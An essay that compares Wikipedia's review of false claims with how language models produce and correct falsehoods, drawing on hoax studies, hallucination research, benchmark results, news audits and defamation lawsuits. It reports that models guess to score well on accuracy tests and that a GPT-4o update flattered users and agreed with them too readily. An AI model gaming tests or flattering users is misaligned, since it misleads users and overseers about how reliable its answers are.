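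A false claim that David Hume took up wrestling went unchallenged for two days, until a vandal filled part of the page with obscenities. An editor removed the obscenities at once and, two minutes later, tagged the wrestling claim as needing a citation. The vandalism had brought the editor to the page, and the editor then read the rest of it.

Wikipedia has since acquired better tools and different volunteers. Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and got "surprisingly similar results". Both rounds were small, and he calls the original method crude. Still, if 15 years of changes had made plausible falsehoods much easier to catch, even a crude test should have shown some improvement. In *It took me years to write it* (2023), a blog post about the repeat, Magnus recalls that many people got used to Wikipedia. He also reports Jim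 Hendler's view that changes in Wikipedia's culture and practices had addressed some of the early worries.

### Hoaxes that survive their first day

Magnus's falsehoods were single sentences in genuine articles. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied articles that were entirely invented. They collected 21,218 articles from English Wikipedia that an editor had flagged as a hoax and the community had then deleted. They measured survival as the time between a patroller's first review of an article and someone flagging it.

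| Time since the patroller's review | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | about 99% |

Most hoaxes that are caught are caught in the first hour, when somebody is reading the page because it is new. After that, detection slows almost to a stop. A hoax that lasted a day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. These figures leave out hoaxes that nobody has found, so the true survival rate must be higher.

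Most of these hoax articles had few readers, with a median of three views a day among those that lasted at least a week. But 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them, so heavy traffic did not guarantee discovery.

Kumar and colleagues compared hoaxes that were caught at patrol with 301 that lasted at least a month and drew regular readers. The successful ones looked like Wikipedia articles. They were longer than genuine new articles, with a median of 134 words against 71, and had nearly as many links to other articles (11 against 12), while the median failed hoax had none. Some hoaxers also seem to have mentioned their subject in other articles first. For 24% of the successful hoaxes, the first such mention appeared less than an hour before the hoax did, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. An editor who wasn't logged in had often added it.

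Reviewers seem to rely heavily on appearance. Editors had wrongly flagged 960 genuine articles as hoaxes, and these tended to be plain text with few links. In an experiment, people saw pairs of articles, one real and one invented, and tried to pick out the hoax without looking anything up. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that also used the author's editing record and earlier mentions of the subject reached 86%. Like the readers, it had no direct information about whether the subject existed, but it used evidence that is harder to fake than formatting.

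### What the worst failures lacked

Wikipedia's errors first became a public scandal over an article that too few people had looked at. In May 2005 an unregistered editor created a biography of John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had worked for Robert Kennedy. It said he was once "thought to have been directly involved in the Kennedy assassinations" (quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, 2020). The biography stayed up until September. Seigenthaler then attacked Wikipedia in USA Today, and the editor eventually admitted he had meant the biography as a joke.

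A patroller could hardly have missed a claim like that, but Wikipedia didn't start patrolling new articles until November 2007. It had begun requiring people to log in before creating an article in January 2006, and it also adopted stricter rules on living people. These reforms addressed what had gone wrong, so the same biography would probably be removed within a day now, but a less sensational lie about an equally obscure person might still last longer.

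Review failed on Chinese Wikipedia because few reviewers could read the sources. Over about ten years, a user called Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles on medieval Russian history, describing invented battles and a huge silver mine at Kashin that never existed. The articles were long and detailed, and they cited Russian books that few Chinese-speaking volunteers could have obtained or understood. Other editors had come to trust the account, so it had none of the marks of a new hoaxer. In 2022 a novelist called Yifan tried to learn more about the silver mine and discovered that Russian speakers couldn't find it in the cited books. Zhemao apologised and admitted to knowing no Russian.

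Croatian Wikipedia had plenty of accessible sources but lacked independent reviewers. For roughly a decade, a small group of nationalist administrators controlled the site. They played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and blocked editors who objected. In 2013 Croatia's education minister warned students not to rely on the site. Its talk pages and page histories worked as they do on English Wikipedia, but when an editor appealed against an administrator, that administrator's friends heard the appeal. The group lost control only around 2020, after people from outside the edition intervened. An assessment published by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2021 described how the group had taken over the project.

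A small edition can go wrong without any such group. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written much of Scots Wikipedia. He meant well, but many of his articles were English with altered spelling, and for years there were too few fluent volunteers to notice. A shortage of volunteers probably also helps explain why low-quality election edits lasted so much longer in Hindi than in English.

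The first premise, that Wikipedia's review limits error well enough, therefore holds only for part of the encyclopedia. Review quickly corrects errors that look wrong on pages many people watch, but it is much less effective against obscure errors, or plausible ones on any page. Anyone could have traced the sentence about Kant's poetry to an edit and deleted it, but nobody did for two days. Zhemao's silver mine stayed up for years, though it was just as open to challenge. To show that chatbots are harder to police than Wikipedia, the comparison has to include these failures of review.

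## Why language models state false things convincingly

The false sentence about Kant's poetry stayed on Wikipedia because it sounded like something a biography would include. Language models routinely make errors of this kind because they are trained to produce text that resembles what people have written, and a false sentence can resemble it as closely as a true one.

### Fluency without the fact

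*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; earlier version 2025) reports how three chatbots answered when asked what "PGGB" stands for. None searched the web, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One real organisation with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

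The wrong answers are well formed because a model can learn grammar far more easily than isolated facts. Spelling and sentence structure follow the same patterns on nearly every page of the training text, and explanations of acronyms all look much alike, but the meaning of one particular acronym may appear once or not at all. A model that hasn't learned that meaning can still write a fluent explanation with the wrong words in it.

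As a result, readers lose a useful clue that a statement may be false. A person inventing a date may hesitate or become vague, and plain text and missing links often expose hoaxes on Wikipedia. A language model by default writes false statements in the same conventional form as true ones. Developers can train it to add phrases such as "I would guess", but these help readers only if they appear more often when the answer is likely to be wrong.

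### Writing a sentence and judging one

False statements in the training text cause some of a language model's errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their proof links writing a true statement to the simpler task of recognising one.

Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half are true ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem then sets a minimum for how often the model writes something false:

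error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

The model can mislabel a statement in two ways. It can accept a false statement by giving it a fairly high probability, and it will then sometimes write that statement. It can also reject a true statement by giving it a low probability. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. True statements can account for only a little of that output, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest must be false. The factor of two arises because true and false statements each make up half of the statements being labelled.

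A question about someone's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model mislabels 10% of the statements in the pile and is perfectly calibrated, at least 19% of its own statements about birthdays will be false.

The theorem holds for any model, but it is informative only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect pre-training to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce δ. The question-and-answer version of the theorem assumes that the training text consists of ideal dialogues, with the same mix of questions that users will ask. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when the assumption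 fails.

### Facts that appear only once

A model mislabels statements more often when the subject has no pattern. It can apply a spelling rule to a word that is rare in its training text, but no rule connects people's names to their birthdays, so it can only guess a birthday that is missing from that text.

Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing estimates them from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a collector catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are each the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A large number of species caught only once suggests that many others remain uncaught.

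The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, perhaps in an obituary, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts small corrections and holds with 99% probability. The bound is uninformative about facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday or the capital of France, but models rarely get those wrong in practice. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by other researchers largely confirmed the relationship.

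Invented references are harder to explain this way. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several websites and in other papers' bibliographies. The bound would therefore allow a model to make few errors about references, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. Similarly, models have miscounted the letters in words because they process text in tokens instead of letters.

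The obscure subjects that Wikipedia's volunteers check least also appear least in a language model's training text. If a reader doubts an article about a minor medieval battle, a chatbot relying only on its training probably won't help much.

### Why hallucination is avoidable

The theorem applies to a model that has finished pre-training and answers from memory, so it doesn't prove that a chatbot must hallucinate. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. A more useful program could answer when it was likely to be right and abstain otherwise. It would abstain far more often than its training text does, so it would no longer be calibrated in the theorem's sense, but fine-tuning is meant to change how the pre-trained model behaves. Retrieval can also supply some of the missing facts, but it can't find a birthday that nobody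 has published.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that hallucination can be fixed. But anyone can check the proof, and its implications for the company's methods are mostly unfavorable. The researchers argue that hallucinations survive fine-tuning because of the tests developers use to compare models, but this explanation is less certain than the proof.

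### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing the right answer, a guess scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better strategy, however small the chance of being right.

A penalty for errors changes this. If the examiner wants an answer only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The same guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, while abstaining still scores 0. A model with exactly a 75% chance of being right breaks even. The threshold can vary with the stakes, since a wrong weight limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong acronym.

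Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They also ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using two versions of the prompt. One contained only the question, and the other added that only correct answers would earn credit and that the models should make their best guess.

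| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini when the two are scored only on right answers to the plain questions, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A single added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from about 21% to 77%. The model had the same information in both cases, so the error rate rose because it guessed more often.

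Another experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. But right answers also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer trying to climb a leaderboard of right answers would reject the change.

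Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. When they did this, the double-answer method improved the scores of all four models they tried, whatever the penalty. Without that method, every model scored below zero at a penalty of 3 points, which is worse than if it had declined every question, even though the prompt had explained the rule.

The experiments show that the choice of scoring rules can make a hallucination fix look good or bad, but not that new rules would make chatbots more truthful. To get that result, developers would have to train models on those rules, and the models would have to stay cautious in ordinary conversations, where users rarely say how sure the model should be before it answers.

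### What models get wrong from memory

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched one called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It tests factual recall in fields including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%, but its net score was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its published scores imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and gave no answer or a partial one to more than a third of the questions. The choice between them depends on whether a user cares more about getting right answers or avoiding false ones.

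The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, including abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1's rate is roughly 69%, although only 22% of its responses were wrong. A model can also get a low rate by hardly ever answering. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best net score on that version, 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Neither set of scores measures how often models are wrong in everyday use.

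Newer models don't always make fewer errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without access to documents. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. Because the conversations were all chosen from past failures, OpenAI warns against treating the results as error rates for ordinary use.

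### Searching for the answer

Error rates in ordinary use, with web search available, are much lower than in recall tests. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, shows that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of the reasoning version's answers and 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

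Aigazine reports lower error rates per claim from OpenAI's December 2025 tests of GPT-5.2, with 0.8% of claims wrong and 5.8% of answers containing a major error. The tests used prompts resembling real conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the answers. In the same tests, GPT-5's reasoning version got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of answers. Its error rate per claim was a quarter of what it had been in August, but its error rate per answer was higher. Changes in prompts and grading can evidently affect measured error rates as much as changes in the model.

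A low error rate per claim can still mean a noticeable error rate per answer. If an answer makes seven claims and each has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 5.5%.

### Real sources that don't support the sentence

A model that searches can still cite a real, relevant source for a claim the source doesn't contain. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the search finds a newspaper article that mentions only the year construction began. The search system passes the article to the model because it is relevant to the question. The model then writes the usual form of answer, "The bridge opened in 1931", using the only year in the article, and links to the article. Unless the developer adds another step, nothing checks that sentence against the article.

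A model can also combine two sources into a claim that neither makes, which on Wikipedia would count as original research.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked the claims in Google's AI Overviews and found that about one in nine had no support in the cited sources. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google responded that an overview sometimes draws on several pages, but a reader who wants to check a claim still needs to know which page it came from.

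The two studies don't show that Google's overviews cite sources more accurately than Wikipedia does. Google's failure rate of one in nine is well below the 27% of cited claims in Wikipedia biographies that failed verification, but the Wikipedia study looked at sentences with footnotes, and most of Google's failures were claims without them.

In its own test, NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a 2025 report in the French magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such report, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, by which point someone who trusted Le Point would probably have stopped reading.

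### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest studies of chatbots' news answers with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

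The widely quoted 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant problem, not the share that were false. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. The closest figure to a misinformation rate is the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, which EBU (2025) says included invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

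The broadcasters had a stake in the result because chatbots compete with them for audiences, and their own journalists did the rating. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the study in a campaign for tighter rules on AI companies. By then the results were nine months old, and they had shown some improvement since a BBC study earlier in 2025.

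NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asks chatbots about falsehoods already circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated the false claim 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to the NewsGuard summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The chatbots therefore neither repeated the claim nor refused to answer 65% of the time, up from 51%. Users got more good answers and more false ones, much as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' scoring argument.

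By January 2026 the rate had fallen to just over 28% across 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit used only ten false claims, so one or two unusually difficult ones could change the result by several percentage points.

NPR worked with NewsGuard on a broader test in July 2026. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six popular chatbots, all with web access, debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russian forces had shelled, all six rejected the premise. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so not all of the remaining quarter plainly repeated propaganda.

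The same test included ordinary search engines, which NPR failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. One good link was enough to pass, even if a reader might have clicked on a bad one. The chatbots still failed less often, which is good evidence that they can improve on search for this kind of question. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories it was asked about.

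Chatbots with web access depend on what others have published. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Publishing a correction doesn't always solve this. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated misinformation about false claims and fake images before and after it published articles on them.

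### Errors per answer and errors in total

An error rate alone is a poor guide to how much misinformation people receive, because the amount also depends on how many questions they ask. More than a billion people use AI. If a billion of them each asked one factual question a day and 1% of the answers were wrong, chatbots would give 10 million wrong answers daily. Halving the error rate would still leave 5 million, and if people then asked twice as many questions, the total would return to 10 million.

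The use of chatbots for news is growing fast enough for this to matter. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used them for news, up from 7% a year earlier (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). In Britain, an Ofcom survey found that one in five people used AI to access news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026). If use per person stayed the same, the error rate would have to fall by 30% to offset growth from 7% to 10% and keep the number of wrong news answers steady.

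More wrong answers from chatbots don't necessarily mean that people believe more falsehoods. Judging by NPR's test, someone who asks a chatbot about a Russian propaganda story may end up better informed than if they had used a search engine. But a chatbot may leave people worse informed if they would otherwise have read a careful newspaper report.

The total number of wrong answers also affects how much work it would take to correct them. Deleting a hoax article from Wikipedia removes it for every later reader, but ten million wrong chatbot answers would be spread across millions of separate conversations.

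## What is missing between a model's answer and its reader

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, the chatbot produced a summary that falsely linked Mark Walters, a radio host, to embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented the accusation, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

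Riehl was unusually well placed to catch the error because he sat on the foundation's board, had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training text. Another reader might have believed the summary, and nobody else could have corrected it, because nobody else had seen it. The argument's second premise is that language models' output meets few of the five conditions for policing errors. This should be easiest to support for a private answer like the one Riehl received.

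### Who else can see it

Other people can see a chatbot's answer only if the user shares it or the provider looks in its records. Asking the same question again may not reproduce it. The model chooses each token partly at random from the likely ones, and the answer also depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, the model version and any pages a search returns that day. An editor who hears about an error on Wikipedia can open the page and read the disputed sentence, but someone who hears that a chatbot has slandered them may ask it the same question and get a harmless answer or a different false claim.

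The person harmed by a false AI answer may be among the last to know about it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Other customers may have left without giving a reason.

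Wolf River blames Google's AI Overviews, which are less private than a chatbot's answers because many people run similar searches. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is also suing Google over these overviews. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he names people who he says saw the same or similar false results. Strangers can sometimes find the error if the search is popular, although its wording may change before they look.

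Nobody outside the company can easily count how many people read a model's answer. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools gave 2,843,917 users false information about him. The judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), records that this number came from the AI itself. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that he himself said routinely misrepresented the truth. Google's logs might give a better figure, but Starbuck can't search them. Wikipedia publishes how often people open each article, although nobody can tell how many of them read a particular sentence.

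### Tracing where it came from

A transcript of a chatbot conversation records the question and answer, but it doesn't show how the model produced the answer. When a model answers from memory, it uses numerical weights adjusted during training on a vast amount of text. A false sentence usually has no single source passage, and no employee wrote it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models and offers a tool that matches phrases in an answer to that text, though a match doesn't prove that the claim came from the matching passage. The most widely used chatbots have no public equivalent.

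Starbuck asked the chatbot and alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but let it stand for now, because at that stage of a lawsuit a Delaware judge must accept any allegation that could possibly be true. The alleged admission is very weak evidence, since the model could have made it up as easily as the crimes.

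Answers with links are easier to trace. A reader can open the cited page and find that it doesn't support the claim, just as a Wikipedia editor would. Wolf River alleges that Google cited many sources for the story about the attorney general and that none of them contained it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence without parole "according to Wikipedia", although Wikipedia's article didn't say so.

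If Keene is right, anyone who read that overview could have refuted it by opening one article. The same effort would have achieved much more on Wikipedia, where the first reader to check a false footnote can delete the sentence for everyone.

### Where to object

Wikipedia puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a claim, but OpenAI leaves the checking to the reader. Its terms of service, which the American Enterprise Institute quotes, include the line "You must evaluate Output for accuracy."

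A user can still argue with the chatbot, press a thumbs-down button or write to the company. None of these starts a public discussion where other people could add evidence, or triggers a rule that unsupported claims must be removed.

Complaining to a company can work well when someone there has the authority and means to act, but Starbuck's account suggests that such a person can be hard to reach. In December 2023 he posted on X about false statements by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. The following February she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had submitted her resignation. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

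The 22 statements in Starbuck's lawsuit were all made after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. Adams hadn't seen the letters and didn't know which falsehoods they listed, so it isn't yet clear what Google had a chance to fix. Google doesn't argue that any of the statements is true, but it did argue that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. That argument wouldn't work for a Wikipedia article, because the fix is to delete the sentence.

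### What a correction changes

When a user tells a chatbot that it is wrong, the software adds the objection to the conversation, and the model generates its next reply from the longer text. The model's weights stay the same. The reply may include an apology and the right answer, but the next user's conversation starts without the objection. Some chatbots store notes about a user, which can carry the correction into that person's later conversations but not into anyone else's. An apology is also poor evidence that the model has detected a mistake, because models sometimes agree with users who are wrong.

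To change what other people read, the provider has to retrain the model, edit a stored fact, filter the output or change the documents that the model retrieves.

Retraining suits faults that affect many answers, such as a tendency to guess. The developer trains the model further on better text or on examples of good answers, or replaces it with a new one. Retraining is a clumsy way to fix one sentence about one person. A few new examples may not change the answer to a differently worded question, and extra training can damage existing abilities, so the developer has to test the whole model again. Old versions also remain in use in other companies' products. If the developer has published the weights, people may be running copies that it can't update.

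Some researchers have tried to change single facts instead. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues treated part of the network as a lookup table. A matrix *W* takes a key *k*, which represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and returns a value, which represents what the model associates with that subject. To move the tower from Paris to Rome, they calculated a new value *v*\* for the tower's key *k*\* and altered *W* to return it. The same alteration changes the value returned for every other key *k* by

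*s*(*k*) × (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where *s*(*k*) = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

*C* summarizes the keys that this part of the network normally receives. For the Eiffel Tower, *s* equals 1, so the edit takes full effect. For an unrelated subject, *s* should be close to 0, so little changes. The risk is that the edit also partly applies to a subject with a similar key, perhaps another Paris landmark, and shifts the model toward placing it in Rome.

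An edit can also change too little. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still recommend it to visitors staying near the Louvre. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested whether editing methods also update related facts. They often did not, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Editing a model is least suited to claims that it invents while answering. Four of the 22 statements about Starbuck said he was at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, so the model may have stored that association. Others said he had a career in adult films, a conviction for shooting a man in the leg, and an abused ex-wife, who didn't exist. Correcting the claim about the shooting would probably not correct the one about the ex-wife.

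A faster method is an output filter, software outside the model that compares the answer with a list and blocks any match. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer and Brian Hood. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had produced a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking his name prevented that claim, but also blocked true answers about him and anyone else called Brian Hood. OpenAI later said one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake.

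The privacy group noyb ran into the same trade-off in 2024, when it complained to Austria's data protection authority about a wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person.

Changing the documents a chatbot retrieves is the closest equivalent to editing Wikipedia. If the chatbot has copied a wrong year from a web page, the page's owner can correct the year, or the provider can stop using the page, and later answers should improve without any change to the model. Often the page is a Wikipedia article, so a volunteer who corrects it can also improve the chatbot's answers.

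This remedy fails when the sources were right all along, as Keene and Wolf River say theirs were. It also failed two publishing companies in Munich. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews had confused them with companies that really were shady and had invented connections between the publishers and those companies. Every page about the shady companies could have been accurate. The publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still returned much the same answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

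Fixing a model does not correct the copies of its old answers. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, and ten users paste the answer into essays, leaflets and a village website before the provider fixes the error, all ten copies stay wrong. A reader who doubts one of them has no original to compare it with. Even if the copy credits ChatGPT, the reader can only go there and ask a new question.

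People copy errors from Wikipedia too, and those copies stay wrong after an editor corrects the article. But Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who reuses its text to credit it. A reader who follows the credit will find the current article, and its page history shows when the error was corrected and usually why. Many people ignore the licence, so this helps less often than it should.

### The provider's own checks

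A company that runs a chatbot can do things that Wikipedia's volunteers can't. It can test a model on thousands of questions before the public sees it, and delay the release if the results are bad. It usually keeps logs of conversations, so its staff could search for an error that one user reported and find out who else received it. Wikipedia's editors have no record of who read a false sentence.

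One update can also improve answers on subjects that nobody has complained about. An update that halved the error rate of a widely used chatbot could prevent millions of wrong answers a day, far more than any patroller could prevent by reverting edits. Complaints seem to help too, since GPT-6 Astra repeated errors that users had reported less often than the previous model did.

This objection is strong if the aim is to reduce the number of false claims people read. An engineer who prevents a million errors has arguably done more than an editor who corrects one, even if nobody can look up what the engineer did.

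A Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors when Walters sued the company over the invented embezzlement. His lawyer argued that a prudent person wouldn't release a system that makes up false statements about people, the ABA Journal reports. The judge answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. She relied on OpenAI's expert, who called those efforts industry-leading and whose evidence Walters hadn't tried to rebut. Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI, as the dominant company, more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it.

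None of that work involved checking the sentence about Walters, which didn't exist until Riehl asked his question. Testers sample a model's behaviour before release to estimate how often it goes wrong, but readers can't use even an excellent estimate to work out which answers are wrong.

User feedback has a different weakness, because people give high ratings to answers they like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's main tests. OpenAI later concluded that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to this. The episode also shows the advantage of central control, since a single decision removed the fault from ChatGPT for everyone.

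Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Companies publish test scores and describe their methods, but a user can't find out whether anyone read a complaint or what changed as a result. Magnus could measure how long the false sentences he added about philosophers survived because Wikipedia's errors and corrections are both public. To make the same measurement for a chatbot, he would need the provider's logs.

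There is a good reason to keep chatbot conversations private, however. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and publishing those conversations would harm far more of them than it helped. Outsiders can also test a chatbot with their own questions without the company's permission, as NewsGuard and the European broadcasters did. These audits can show that a model often repeats a known falsehood, but they are much less likely to discover that it gave one customer false information about one solar contractor.

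Checking a model and checking a claim also overlap somewhat. Wikipedia's bots look for patterns too, and many of its footnotes evidently go unread. AI providers can have software compare each sentence of an answer with the retrieved pages before the user sees it. But on Wikipedia, any stranger can also check any sentence at any time and act on the result.

### Who answers for the error

Walters lost in May 2025 on three grounds. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings Riehl had seen, and that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

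Private answers are hard to sue over, as well as to police, because few people see them. Tedone expects a similar claim would be hard to win in England, where the law requires serious harm to a person's reputation, which an answer seen by one sceptical reader is unlikely to cause. She also doubts that warnings will protect companies forever, because as people come to rely on chatbots at work, courts may find it harder to hold that no reasonable user would believe one.

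Wolf River has a stronger case than Walters. It doesn't appear to be a public figure, so it probably won't have to meet the higher standard of fault that US law applies to public figures. It can also point to lost business. It alleges that in March 2025 a customer who had read the false claims cancelled a $150,000 contract, even after the chief executive explained that they were untrue. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state court without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone.

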